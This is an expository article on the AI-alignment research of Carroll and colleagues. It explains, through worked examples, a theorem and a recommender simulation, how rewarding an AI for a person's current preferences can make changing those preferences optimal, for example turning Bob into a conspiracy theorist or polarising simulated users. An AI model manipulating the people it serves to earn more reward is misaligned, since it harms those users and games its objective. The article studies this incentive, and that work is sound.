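# When rewarding an AI for a person's current preferences makes it optimal to change them

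## Rewarding an assistant by what the person wants at each moment

Many AI systems learn from reward. Training scores each action and adjusts the system until its actions get higher total scores. When the system serves a person, the score represents how well an action suits that person. People's preferences often change over weeks and years, although designers usually assume they stay the same. A system that picks what someone reads, hears or talks about is one of the things that can change them. If each action is scored by what the person wants at that moment, a plan that first changes the person's preferences may collect more reward than a plan that serves the person as they are.

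In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a formal model for working out when rewarding an AI for a person's current preferences makes it optimal to change them. In their opening example, Alice tells her AI assistant, for health reasons, to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and some time later asks it to order fast food. If training rewards the assistant for Alice's future satisfaction, soothing her worries about health may earn more reward than continually encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then end up satisfied with a result that her earlier self might have found horrifying.

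A good deal of research outside AI supports the premise that preferences change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) surveys research in which people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their first preference was weak or uncertain. It also covers research in which hunger, scarcity or the wording of a question changes what people say they want.

### From one reward function to several

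The standard model for decisions in sequence is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S (the situations the world can be in), a set of actions A, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) that gives a number to each such move. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the past matters only through the present state. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. The usual goal is the policy with the highest expected total over H steps:

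$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

One function R judges every step, from the first to the last.

Carroll and colleagues relax the assumption that a person's reward function stays fixed. Their Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, adds a set Θ of preference states. A preference state θ is the part of the person's mind that determines which reward function, $R_\theta$, they apply now. The same person can therefore give different rewards at different times to the same action with the same result. The transition function becomes $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, so an action can change the state of the world, the person's preferences, or both.

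The authors call θ a person's "cognitive state" because it includes beliefs, moods and biases as well as preferences. Informally, they take $R_\theta$ to be the reward function that the best available learning technique would produce if applied to the person today. One awkward consequence is that a person who has just eaten breakfast and does not want another may register as having a new reward function, though the authors doubt that such a case deserves the name. θ also combines things that Kanwal and Tran distinguish, such as momentary wants, practical goals, commitments of identity and lasting values. This does little harm when computing optimal plans, because the calculation uses only the numerical reward the person would give.

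### The real-time reward objective

With several reward functions in play, somebody has to decide which one judges each step. An obvious answer is the one the person has at that step. This is the real-time reward objective:

$$U_{\mathrm{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The only change from the ordinary sum is the subscript $\theta_t$, which can make it optimal to change the person's preferences. In an invented example, a music service plays either familiar songs or jazz in each session. The listener is indifferent to jazz at first, but one session of it makes them permanently fond of jazz, starting with the next session. Familiar songs don't change their preferences. The listener's scores are as follows.

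| Listener's preference state | Familiar songs | Jazz |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to jazz | 3 | 1 |
| Fond of jazz | 2 | 6 |

Over three sessions, playing only familiar songs earns 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, while playing only jazz earns 1 + 6 + 6 = 13. The listener is indifferent to jazz in the first session and gives it 1, but has grown fond of it by the second and gives it 6 from then on. No other sequence scores higher. For example, playing familiar songs once and then jazz twice earns 3 + 1 + 6 = 10. The highest-scoring plan therefore starts with music the listener does not want at the time.

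If the indifferent listener instead judges all three sessions, including those after the change, jazz throughout scores only 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Familiar songs still score 9, so the ranking flips. The two calculations differ only in which preferences are used to score each session; the music and the listener are the same.

### Preferences as part of the environment

Nobody has to program the service to go after the listener's taste. It follows from ordinary planning, once θ sits beside the other facts that actions can alter. Combine the world state and the preference state into one larger state (s, θ), let the reward for a step be $R_\theta(s, a, s')$, and the DR-MDP with the real-time objective becomes an ordinary MDP. The standard method for solving it works backwards from the end. Write $V_k(s, \theta)$ for the best expected total with k steps left, and set $V_0 = 0$. Then

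$$V_k(s,\theta) = \max_a \sum_{s',\theta'} T(s',\theta' \mid s,\theta,a)\,\big[R_\theta(s,a,s') + V_{k-1}(s',\theta')\big]$$

The last term creates the incentive to change the person's preferences. An action earns credit for both its immediate score and the value of the preference state it produces, just as a chess move earns credit for the position it leads to.

The music case has only one world state, so the calculation is short. With one session left, the best available score is 3 from an indifferent listener and 6 from a fond one. With two left, the best total from an indifferent listener is 3 + 3 = 6 if the assistant starts with familiar songs and 1 + 6 = 7 if it starts with jazz, so jazz is better. The best total from a fond listener is 12. With three left and an indifferent listener, starting with familiar songs gives 3 + 7 = 10 and starting with jazz gives 1 + 12 = 13. Fondness for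 jazz has a value of its own in this calculation, just as a charged battery would have for a robot.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, described this as an incentive to shift users' preferences "so they are easier to satisfy". In the formal setting, "easier to satisfy" means only that a higher score per step is achievable. The fond listener is easier to satisfy because the service can get 6 per session from them and only 3 from the indifferent one. These scores don't measure whether the fond listener is happier or leads a better life. The fond listener might just give higher scores, and whether scores can be compared across preference states at all is open to dispute.

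Adding θ to the state is an approach that generalises. Carroll and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, prove that for any way of scoring whole histories of states, preference states and actions, there is an ordinary MDP with the same optimal policies. Their construction stores the full history in the state and gives no reward until the end, when it gives the whole score. For real-time reward, adding the current θ to the state is enough.

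Treating (s, θ) as a combined state solves the changing-preferences problem for finding the optimal policy under a given objective, but it doesn't help choose the objective. According to the paper, real-time reward is only one possible choice, even though $\theta_t$ may seem the natural thing to plug in at step t. A step begins in $\theta_t$ and ends in $\theta_{t+1}$, and the two may assign it different rewards. People also have views about what should happen to them in states of mind they are not in. For example, someone may object now to a future in which they are happily manipulated. Real-time reward leaves that objection out of the sum for the future steps. It also leaves out the indifferent listener's score of 1 for later jazz sessions.

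Recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning (training by reward over many steps) to maximise clicks or watch time come close to optimising the real-time objective, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. According to Carroll and colleagues, this comparison treats engagement as the user's reward and assumes that the system's record of a user reveals their preference state, that preferences respond to content in the same way across users, and that training covers the people and situations the system will meet. They add that most recommenders at the time optimised engagement only one step ahead, so the comparison applies to those that optimise it over a long horizon.

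### What counts as influence

To claim that a system influenced someone, one needs an answer to "compared with what?" Carroll and colleagues compare with inaction. They assume an action that amounts to doing nothing, and they call the policy that always takes it the inaction policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{noop}}$. Under that policy the person's preference states $\theta_0, \theta_1, \ldots, \theta_{H-1}$ follow some probability distribution, the natural evolution. A policy π influences the person if it produces a different distribution:

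$$\mathbb{P}(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\mathrm{noop}})$$

Any difference from the baseline counts as influence, however small and in whatever direction. If a listener would have tired of familiar songs anyway, a service that keeps them interested in those songs is influencing them. The baseline can be hard to define. A music service that plays nothing is hardly a service, so the example treats playing familiar songs as inaction. The authors make a similar choice for a news recommender and call it somewhat arbitrary. In their 2022 work on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues had already used the way users' preferences would shift without interference as one candidate for a "safe" region of change.

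An influence incentive exists when every optimal policy influences the person. In the music case, a listener who has become fond of jazz scores it at 6. Over two sessions, playing jazz twice earns 1 + 6 = 7 and playing familiar songs twice earns 3 + 3 = 6, so there is an influence incentive. If the fond listener scored jazz at 5 instead, both plans would earn 6. Influencing the listener would still be optimal, but so would leaving the listener alone, so there would be no influence incentive.

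In another respect the definition is broad, because it requires no intention and no causal route from the person's preferences to the score. The paper's example is an objective that rewards only randomness in the system's choices. The best policy acts at random, and if random actions happen to shift people's preferences, that counts as an influence incentive. Earlier work on incentives would have classed this as an accidental side effect. The broad definition is more useful for predicting what will happen to people if the optimisation succeeds than for explaining why.

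### How far ahead, and which states are within reach

The horizon H is the number of steps over which the reward adds up. In the music case, familiar songs beat jazz by 3 to 1 at H = 1, but jazz wins from H = 2 on. A finite horizon can mean either episode length or planning depth. Carroll and colleagues mostly use episode length, where the interaction ends after H steps and the best action can depend on how many remain. If the listener is somehow still indifferent in the last session, the optimal policy plays familiar songs. With planning depth, the interaction continues, and at every step the system looks H steps ahead, takes the first action of the best plan and then plans again. A service with a planning depth of 2 plays jazz whenever it meets an indifferent listener, because it always plans as if two steps remain.

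A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by $\gamma^t$, where the first session is step 0. Compared with playing familiar songs for three sessions, playing jazz loses two points in the first session and gains three in each later one, for a discounted difference of −2 + 3γ + 3γ². At γ = 0.5 the difference is 0.25, so jazz is still ahead. At γ = 0.4 it is −0.32, and the best plan leaves the listener's tastes unchanged. Carroll and colleagues add up rewards without discounting, so any discounted version of their examples extends their model.

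Average reward is the reward per step in the long run:

$$\bar r(\pi, s, \theta) = \lim_{h \to \infty} \frac{1}{h}\, U_{\mathrm{RT}}(\text{first } h \text{ steps under } \pi, \text{ starting from } s, \theta)$$

Playing jazz forever gives an average reward of (1 + 6(h − 1))/h, or 6 − 5/h, over h sessions. The average is 5.5 after ten sessions and 5.95 after a hundred, and it approaches 6 in the limit. Playing familiar songs always averages 3. The low reward from the first jazz session does not affect the limit, which is why average reward is the natural measure in the theorem about permanent shifts over long horizons.

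For a preference shift to increase its reward, the system must also be able to bring the shift about. A preference state is reachable if some policy produces it with positive probability at some step. Carroll and colleagues restrict their model to reachable states, which excludes the ideal observers of moral philosophy, people with full information and perfect calm whose preferences might be the ones worth serving. An agent also cannot carry out a shift that takes more steps than its horizon.

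Finally, a preference state is absorbing if a person who enters it never leaves, whatever the system does. Fondness for jazz is absorbing in the example, so the system loses two points once and then earns the higher score in every remaining session. If the fondness wore off before each new session, playing jazz would earn 1 point per session and leaving the listener alone would earn 3, so leaving the listener alone would be optimal however many sessions there were.

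## A one-step shift: the user turned into a conspiracy theorist

Carroll and colleagues use an example to show how real-time reward can favour influence that most people would object to. At every step, Bob's AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If it does nothing, he is his ordinary self, even if he was a conspiracy theorist before. The world has only one state, so only Bob's preference state changes. It is natural when he is his ordinary self and influenced when he is a conspiracy theorist. He starts out natural, and his scores are as follows.

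| Bob's preference state | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Each row applies to all of Bob's possible futures. Natural Bob gives −100 to being shown conspiracy theories even in a future where he has come to like them, and influenced Bob gives −100 to a step without them. If natural Bob judges three steps, doing nothing earns 30 and showing the content earns −300. If influenced Bob judges them, doing nothing earns −300 and showing the content earns 300. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is best according to every reachable preference state. Under real-time reward, the system's own actions determine which of Bob's preferences are used to calculate the reward.

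### Counting the steps

Doing nothing earns 10 at each of H steps, or 10H in total. Showing the content at every step earns −100 from natural Bob at the first step and 100 from influenced Bob at each of the remaining H − 1 steps.

| Horizon H | Do nothing: 10H | Show content: −100 + 100(H − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

Influencing Bob earns more than doing nothing from H = 3 onwards. With one step, Bob gives his only score before his preferences change. With two, natural Bob's −100 and influenced Bob's 100 add up to 0, while doing nothing earns 20.

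Plans that show the content only some of the time earn less than showing it at every step. If the system waits one step before showing the content, it gains 10 at the start but loses a step worth 100 at the end, so over four steps it earns 110 instead of 200. Letting Bob return to his natural state earns even less, because influenced Bob gives −100 to the step in which the content stops.

Carroll and colleagues state in their main text that for any horizon above two, the optimal policy shows the content whatever state Bob is in. This is exactly right for a system that plans at least three steps ahead. In an episode of fixed length, the one exception is when Bob is in his natural state and only one or two steps remain. The optimal policy never reaches that situation, because it changes Bob at the first step and keeps him changed.

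An appendix to the same paper contradicts the main text. It sorts kinds of influence by how the best plan changes as the horizon grows, and lists Bob's case as influence that is optimal at every horizon. The totals for one and two steps show that this is wrong. The appendix correctly lists another case as suboptimal at short horizons and optimal at longer ones. In that case, doing nothing earns 1, the first act of influence earns −10, and later ones earn 10. These are Bob's scores divided by ten, which doesn't change which plan is best, so both cases belong in the same category.

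The listing for Bob would be right under a different objective, final reward, which evaluates every step using the preferences Bob ends up with. Showing him the content once would then give a reward of 100 under his changed preferences, compared with 10 for doing nothing, so influencing him would give more reward even at H = 1.

### The break-even rule

Carroll and colleagues give the scores and the horizon for this example. A general rule for shifts that take one step follows with a little algebra. At the first step the system earns −100 when it could have earned 10, so the shift cost c is 110. At every later step it earns 100 when it could have earned 10, so the shift gain g is 90. The system pays the cost once and collects the gain H − 1 times. Influence therefore pays when

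$$(H-1)\,g > c, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad H > 1 + \frac{c}{g}$$

For Bob, 1 + 110/90 is about 2.22, and the first whole number above it is 3.

Discounting leads to a similar condition. Suppose the interaction never ends and the system discounts later rewards by γ. The advantage of influence over doing nothing is then

$$-c + g\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \cdots) = -c + \frac{g\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

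which is positive when

$$\gamma > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

With Bob's numbers, the threshold for γ is 110/200 = 0.55. At γ = 0.5, doing nothing forever is worth 20 and showing the content forever is worth 0. At γ = 0.6, doing nothing is worth 25 and showing the content is worth 50.

We can read γ as the probability that the interaction continues after each step, so the interaction lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. Rearranging the discounting condition gives 1/(1 − γ) > 1 + c/g, so this average must exceed 2.22 steps, the same threshold as for the fixed horizon. The thresholds match only if the shift takes one step and the gain stays constant.

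When a system has both a finite horizon and a discount factor, influence is optimal only at a higher discount factor than with an infinite horizon. Over two steps, no discount factor is high enough. Over three steps, the discounted gains come to 90γ + 90γ², which exceeds 110 only when γ is above about 0.71. The threshold falls to about 0.61 over four steps and approaches 0.55 as the horizon grows.

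The next table shows both thresholds recalculated after changing one of Bob's scores at a time. The third column gives the shortest undiscounted horizon at which influence is optimal, and the last gives the value that γ must exceed for influence to be optimal in an endless interaction.

| Change to Bob's scores | c and g | Shortest H | γ above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 and 90 | 3 | 0.55 |
| Natural Bob gives the content −45 | 55 and 90 | 2 | 0.38 |
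| Natural Bob gives the content −210 | 220 and 90 | 4 | 0.71 |
| Influenced Bob gives the content 55 | 110 and 45 | 4 | 0.71 |
| Influenced Bob gives the content 20 | 110 and 10 | 13 | 0.92 |
| Natural Bob gives doing nothing 50 | 150 and 50 | 5 | 0.75 |

The thresholds depend only on the ratio of c to g, so doubling the loss has the same effect as halving the gain. Even a gain of 10 per step eventually outweighs a loss of 110. The two plans tie at H = 12, and influence is ahead from H = 13.

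In the last row, natural Bob is more content with being left alone, so changing him loses more reward during the shift and yields a smaller gain, g, afterwards. If the system could earn 100 per step from natural Bob, g would be zero and no horizon would be long enough to make changing him worthwhile. The incentive to change a person therefore depends heavily on how well the system can serve them without changing them.

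All of this assumes a planner that already knows how Bob will react, but a learning system can arrive at a similar plan by trial and error. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) reports simulations of Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action from experience. The algorithm consistently learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations, so that later recommendations matching their new views succeeded more reliably. As in Bob's case, the influence came first and the benefit afterwards, though the researchers had designed how the simulated users would react.

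### Why Bob stays influenced

Unlike the jazz listener's new taste, Bob's influenced state is not absorbing, since a single step of doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The shift lasts because showing him the content both satisfies influenced Bob and keeps him influenced. Each showing earns a reward of 100, and the system needs no separate action to maintain the shift.

Suppose influenced Bob's two scores are swapped, so that he gives 100 to being left alone and −100 to more conspiracy content. The best available score from influenced Bob is still 100, but collecting it returns him to his natural state, and keeping him influenced scores −100 per step. If the system alternates between the two actions, it gets −100 and then 100, an average of zero. Doing nothing to natural Bob scores 10 every step, so influencing him is not optimal at any horizon. For influence to be optimal, the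 new preference state must offer a high score that the system can collect without undoing the shift too soon.

If something interrupted the content for one step, Bob would go back to normal, and a system with at least three steps left would gain overall by taking the 110 loss again. People may also return to their old preferences on their own, but Bob never does while the content continues.

### Are Bob's scores reasonable?

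A defender of real-time reward could say that the example is rigged, because if becoming a conspiracy theorist were really so bad for Bob, natural Bob should give it a score low enough to outweigh everything that follows. The penalty this requires grows with the horizon. To prevent influence over 100 steps, the initial loss in reward would have to be at least 99 × 90 = 8,910, so natural Bob would have to give the content a score of −8,900 or less.

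Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. Natural Bob would be setting his score to defeat influenced Bob, who could then raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop. Carroll and colleagues also defend the original numbers as plausible answers if a designer asked a person, in each state of mind, to rate every possible step. Someone who dislikes conspiracy theorists might well object to being shown conspiracy material even if he were to become one, and perhaps especially then.

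The incentive to influence Bob also depends on the scale of influenced Bob's scores. If we divide both of them by ten, he gives 10 to the content and −10 to doing nothing. He still prefers the content, and natural Bob's scores are unchanged, but g is now zero and the incentive is gone. The thresholds of three steps and 0.55 are therefore meaningful only if 100 points from influenced Bob are worth ten times as much as 10 points from natural Bob.

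Real-time reward relies on the assumptions that scores from different preference states are comparable and that a person's scores at different times can be added up. Philosophers and economists dispute both. Carroll and colleagues accept the adding for the purposes of their paper and try to remain neutral on comparability.

### The same numbers with a personal trainer

Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energized, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, she rates being left alone 10 and being nudged −100. When energized, she rates being left alone −100 and being nudged 100. When energized, she also wants the trainer to nudge her when she is tired, even though she knows she won't want it then.

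This example, also from Carroll and colleagues, has the same mathematical structure as Bob's. The shift again lowers reward by 110 at first and then raises it by 90 per step, so nudging is optimal in interactions of three or more steps, or in endless ones with a discount factor above 0.55. Their table of best policies for systems that replan at every step correctly shows the nudging starting at planning depths above two. It shows the influence on Bob starting at depths above one, although the numbers are identical.

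Many people who would object to what happens to Bob will think that Diana's trainer is doing its job. Carroll and colleagues also call the influence on Bob undesirable, but they consider the nudging of Diana hard to assess, because she may be right to want some peace and the trainer may be paternalistic. If the right thing to do is to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, no objective that uses only the states, actions, transitions and scores can get both cases right, because these are the same in both. A designer could choose a suitable objective for each case by hand, but a general assistant, or a social media feed that affects people's hobbies and politics at once, would need a single objective that works in all cases.

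An obvious objection is that the model leaves out important facts, such as whether the theories are false or whether Diana's health is at stake. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on such omissions. But they doubt that designers could get people to express everything relevant as numbers, and they think a system could quite plausibly learn the same or very similar scores for two cases that call for opposite behaviour.

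Limiting the amount of influence has the same problem. Kanwal and Tran propose a cap on how far a person's expected preferences may move from where they would have been under a baseline policy, with one limit for the total and another for any single step. If the baseline is doing nothing and the two preference states are equally far apart in both examples, Bob's and Diana's changes count equally against the cap. Each of them is away from the baseline for two of the three steps, so a cap that protects Bob from conspiracy theories also stops the trainer from getting Diana off the couch. Kanwal and Tran let cultural and developmental context affect the choice of baseline, which could distinguish the two cases. If Diana's baseline were a week in which a friend takes her to the gym, the trainer's nudges would hardly move her from it. Somebody would still have to decide that this is the right baseline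 for Diana, which can't be determined from her scores.

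## A permanent shift: the theorem for long horizons

Bob's and Diana's totals are easy to add up because their world has only one state and changing them takes one step. In more complex settings, a system may need many steps to change the person, and its reward may vary from step to step afterwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem for such settings when the change is permanent. Roughly, if the system can earn more per step in the long run after the change than it could without it, influence is optimal at every sufficiently long horizon, however much reward the system loses in making the change.

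The theorem does not specify how long the horizon needs to be, and the last step of the published proof has a gap. The result still holds, because an argument about loops closes the gap. The same argument also gives an explicit horizon that is long enough.

### What the theorem requires

The theorem applies to what Carroll and colleagues call a 2-reward DR-MDP. The world has finitely many states and actions, and each action in a given state has only one possible result. The person has two possible preference states, θ_old and θ_new, and starts in θ_old with the world in state $s_0$. To move the person to θ_new, the system must take the influence action $a_\Delta$ in world state $s_\Delta$, which it can reach from $s_0$. The state θ_new is absorbing, so the person never returns to θ_old.

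Write $s'_\Delta$ for the world state right after the shift, and $\Pi_0$ for the set of policies that never bring θ_new about. The condition is that some policy π satisfies

$$\bar r(\pi, s'_\Delta, \theta_{\text{new}}) - \max_{\pi_0 \in \Pi_0} \bar r(\pi_0, s_0, \theta_{\text{old}}) > \epsilon$$

where $\bar r$ is average reward and ε is a positive number. If the condition holds, every policy that is optimal for real-time reward influences the person once the horizon H is large enough.

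The two averages start from different states. The average after the shift starts from $s'_\Delta$, so if causing the shift makes something valuable in the world unavailable, the first term already includes that loss. The theorem also assumes that the person stays in θ_old when the system does nothing, because inaction is the baseline for influence. If inaction alone produced the shift, a policy that produced it in the same way would not count as influence.

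An invented example will help with the proof. A streaming service shows a viewer one programme per session. An ordinary episode of a drama series scores 4, and the service never runs out of them. The series finale scores 10, but then the viewer cancels and every later session scores 0. The service can also show introductions to ballet, which score 0. Three in a row permanently turn the viewer into a ballet lover, who gives 7 to every ballet and 0 to anything else.

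The world has four states: the viewer has seen zero, one or two introductions, or has cancelled. The shift happens when the service shows a third introduction to a viewer who has just seen two, and the count then returns to zero. The best long-run average is 4 without the shift, from ordinary episodes, and 7 after it. These averages more than satisfy the theorem's condition, so influence must be optimal at long horizons.

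### The proof

Carroll and colleagues construct one policy that influences the person and compare it with every policy that doesn't. They start from the policy π in the condition. If π randomises, they replace it with a deterministic policy π′ that earns at least as much on average. Let k be the smallest number of steps in which the system can reach $s_\Delta$ and take the influence action there. The policy $\pi_k$ follows this shortest route to the shift and then behaves like π′. In the example, k is 3, and $\pi_k$ shows three introductions followed by ballet forever.

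The long-run averages exist because the world is finite and nothing in it is random. If a policy chooses each action from the current world state and preference state, some combination of the two must eventually repeat. From then on the policy follows the same loop, and its long-run average is the average over that loop.

The next step is a lemma showing that the first k steps make no difference to the average. Let D be the total reward from those steps and $G_{h-k}$ the total from the remaining h − k. Then

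$$\frac{D + G_{h-k}}{h} = \frac{D}{h} + \frac{h-k}{h}\cdot\frac{G_{h-k}}{h-k}$$

As h grows, D/h goes to 0 and (h − k)/h goes to 1, so only the average from the shift onwards remains. In the example, the average over h sessions is 7(h − 3)/h, or 7 − 21/h, which approaches 7.

So $\pi_k$, started from the beginning, has a long-run average that exceeds the best average without influence by more than ε. For any policy $\pi_i$ that never causes the shift, the difference between the two policies' averages converges to a number above ε, so at every horizon h beyond some $H_i$, the total reward of $\pi_k$ is more than εh higher. To get one horizon that works against every such policy, Carroll and colleagues take the largest of the $H_i$, on the grounds that a finite model has only finitely many policies.

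### Plans that depend on the time left

A finite model has finitely many policies if each policy chooses its action from the current state alone. With |S| world states and |A| actions, there are at most $|A|^{|S|}$ of these policies for a person in θ_old. But according to the paper's appendix, the best action with a fixed horizon can also depend on how many steps remain. If the policy may change at every step, there can be as many as $|A|^{|S|H}$ policies. This number grows with the horizon $H$, so there may be no largest $H_i$.

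In the streaming example, the best plan without the shift is to show ordinary episodes until the last session and then the finale, for a total of 4(H − 1) + 10 = 4H + 6. No fixed rule does this, because a fixed rule would show the finale either at once or never. The best plan also differs for each H.

| Horizon H | Best plan with the shift | Best fixed rule without it | Best plan of any kind without it |
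|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 16 | 22 |
| 8 | 35 | 32 | 38 |
| 9 | 42 | 36 | 42 |
| 10 | 49 | 40 | 46 |
| 20 | 119 | 80 | 86 |

The shift ties with the best alternative at H = 9 and is ahead from H = 10. Comparing it only with fixed rules makes it seem better from H = 8.

In this example, the gap in the proof only moves the threshold. In a world with infinitely many states, plans of this kind could make the theorem false. Suppose the service can also hold an episode back, which scores 0 but adds one session worth 16 to a closing marathon. The viewer cancels when the marathon ends, so any plan that includes a marathon has a long-run average of 0. The best long-run average without the shift is therefore still 4, and the theorem's condition still holds. Yet the service can choose a different marathon plan for each even horizon H, spending half the sessions holding episodes back and the other half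 on the marathon, for a total of 8H. The shift earns 7H − 21, which is always less.

This requires a store of episodes that can grow without limit, and so a separate world state for each possible size. A complete proof has to rule out such plans by using the fact that the world has finitely many states, and counting policies doesn't do that.

### A repair, and a horizon that is long enough

The repair is to shorten paths through the world's n states. Any plan that keeps the person in θ_old follows such a path. Whenever the path returns to a state it has already visited, we can cut out the loop between the two visits, and the rest is still a possible path. After enough cuts, no state appears twice, so at most n − 1 steps remain.

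Let $\mu_{\text{old}}$ be the best long-run average without the shift. No loop that has been cut out can average more than $\mu_{\text{old}}$, since the system could have travelled to that loop and repeated it forever. Each leftover step earns at most M, the highest score the person ever gives in θ_old. One further step needs allowing for. A plan can take the influence action at the very last step, too late for the new preferences to judge anything, and the definition doesn't count this as influence. The total for a plan that does not influence the person is therefore at most

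$$\mu_{\text{old}}\,H + n\,(M - \mu_{\text{old}})$$

The second term doesn't depend on H. A plan can gain at most this constant by exploiting when the episode ends. The bound also holds for randomised policies, since their expected total is an average over paths.

A similar count works for the plan that makes the shift. Let $\mu_{\text{new}}$ be the best long-run average after the shift and L the lowest score the person gives in θ_new. After the first k steps, the best later policy may need some time to reach its loop, and the end of the episode may interrupt the last round. These leftover steps again number at most n − 1, so the total is at least

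$$D + \mu_{\text{new}}(H-k) - (n-1)(\mu_{\text{new}} - L)$$

The shift gain g is now the difference between the two averages, $\mu_{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{old}}$. The cost of the whole transition is $C = k\mu_{\text{old}} - D$, which is what k steps at the old average would have earned minus what they did earn. Comparing the two totals shows that every optimal policy influences the person whenever

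$$H > k + \frac{C + (n-1)(\mu_{\text{new}} - L) + n(M - \mu_{\text{old}})}{g}$$

This proves the theorem and gives a horizon. The jazz listener has one world state and changes in one step, so n and k are both 1 and M equals $\mu_{\text{old}}$. The formula then reduces to the earlier rule, H > 1 + c/g, and correctly gives two sessions.

For the streaming service, the formula gives 3 + (12 + 21 + 24)/3 = 22, so influence is guaranteed to be optimal from H = 23. It actually becomes optimal at H = 10. The formula is cautious because it uses only the world's size and its extreme scores. It allows for four steps as good as the finale, although the viewer watches the finale only once, and for weak sessions after the shift, although there are none. Correcting both gives 3 + (12 + 6)/3 = 9, the exact break-even point.

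### A cost that is paid only once

The theorem's condition doesn't depend on how much reward is lost during the shift. Suppose each introduction to ballet scored −1,000 instead of 0. The average after the shift would still be 7 and the average without it 4, so influence would still be optimal at long horizons. The transition cost C would rise from 12 to 3,012, and the break-even point would move from 9 sessions to 1,009. A larger one-off loss therefore delays the point at which influence becomes optimal but doesn't prevent it. This is true only of long undiscounted horizons, because a discount factor keeps the early steps important however long the interaction lasts.

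A fixed penalty for changing someone therefore only postpones the incentive. The penalty natural Bob would have needed to impose grew with the horizon for the same reason. A penalty that applies to the system at every step after the shift can remove the incentive at all horizons if it is larger than g. If the ballet lover regretted the change and gave every session 3 points less because of it, the average after the shift would fall to 4 and the margin would be gone.

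### Reaching the new preferences and staying there

Reachability ensures that k is finite. If this viewer could never learn to like ballet, the 7 points per session that ballet lovers give would not affect the service's best plan.

The simulation in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* offers a check on this, although the theorem doesn't apply to it directly because its users respond at random and change gradually. Kasirzadeh and Evans had a recommender make 30 recommendations per episode from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, with a reward of 1 for each click and a discount factor of 0.999. The five types of user were strong left, moderate left, centrist, moderate right and strong right. A strong-left user, for example, started with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on left-wing content and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other sources. Showing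 left- or right-wing users content from the opposing side made them, on average, more likely to click on content from their own side. The recommender could not change the centrist. The researchers trained it with table-based Q-learning, which provably converges on the best policy, and then ran 10,000 test episodes with each user. With left-wing users, it mostly spent the first quarter of the episode identifying the user's type, the second quarter showing right-wing content that they seldom clicked on, and the second half showing left-wing content. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist, it kept to the content the user already preferred. The researchers had programmed which users could be changed, so the result isn't evidence about real centrists, but it does show an algorithm learning, from clicks alone, which users were worth trying to change. The benefit may have been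 small, since a crude policy that recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the most successful source earned similar rewards.

Because the shift is permanent in the published proof, $\pi_k$ never has to handle a person who has gone back to θ_old. The loop argument also works without permanence, with two changes. $\mu_{\text{new}}$ becomes the best average over everything that may follow the shift, including returns, and the count of leftover steps after the shift uses 2n combinations of world state and preference state instead of n world states. This version covers Bob, whose shift is reversible, while the published theorem does not.

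Permanence does guarantee that the system has to cause the shift only once. If the viewer's love of ballet lapsed after every performance, three introductions and a ballet would earn 7 points over four sessions, an average of 1.75. After the shift, the service could then do no better than return to ordinary episodes at 4 points each, so the margin would be zero.

### When the averages don't settle the matter

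The margin ε must be greater than zero, but it can be arbitrarily small. If the two averages are equal, the outcome depends on one-off gains and losses. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, the best plan alternates forever between influence and inaction as the horizon grows one step at a time.

The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the new ballet lover gives 30 to the first performance and 0 to everything after it. The average after the shift is then 0, well below 4, so the condition fails. But over H sessions, the service can show ordinary episodes until four sessions remain, then three introductions and one ballet. This earns 4(H − 4) + 30 = 4H + 14, which beats the 4H + 6 available without the shift. Influence is therefore still optimal at every horizon of four sessions or more.

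That example depends on the episode having an end. If H is instead a planning depth of five or more, the service always plans to leave the introductions until later. It shows another ordinary episode, plans again and never reaches them.

The same thing can happen when the condition holds. Suppose the ballet lover's scores alternate between 14 and 0, starting with 14, so the average is still 7. With nine sessions to plan for, starting the introductions at once leaves six sessions of ballet, worth 42. Showing one ordinary episode first earns 4 and leaves five sessions of ballet, which are also worth 42 because the plan now ends on a 14. Waiting one session is the best plan, with a total of 46 against 42 for leaving the viewer alone. But a service that replans with a depth of nine will face the same choice every session and keep waiting, so it never carries out the shift it plans. At a depth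 of ten, it would start immediately. Carroll and colleagues refer to a "planning horizon" in the theorem, but the proof compares totals over H steps. It shows that the best plan of that length influences the person, which determines what the system will do only if it follows the plan through.

### Chance, and more than two preference states

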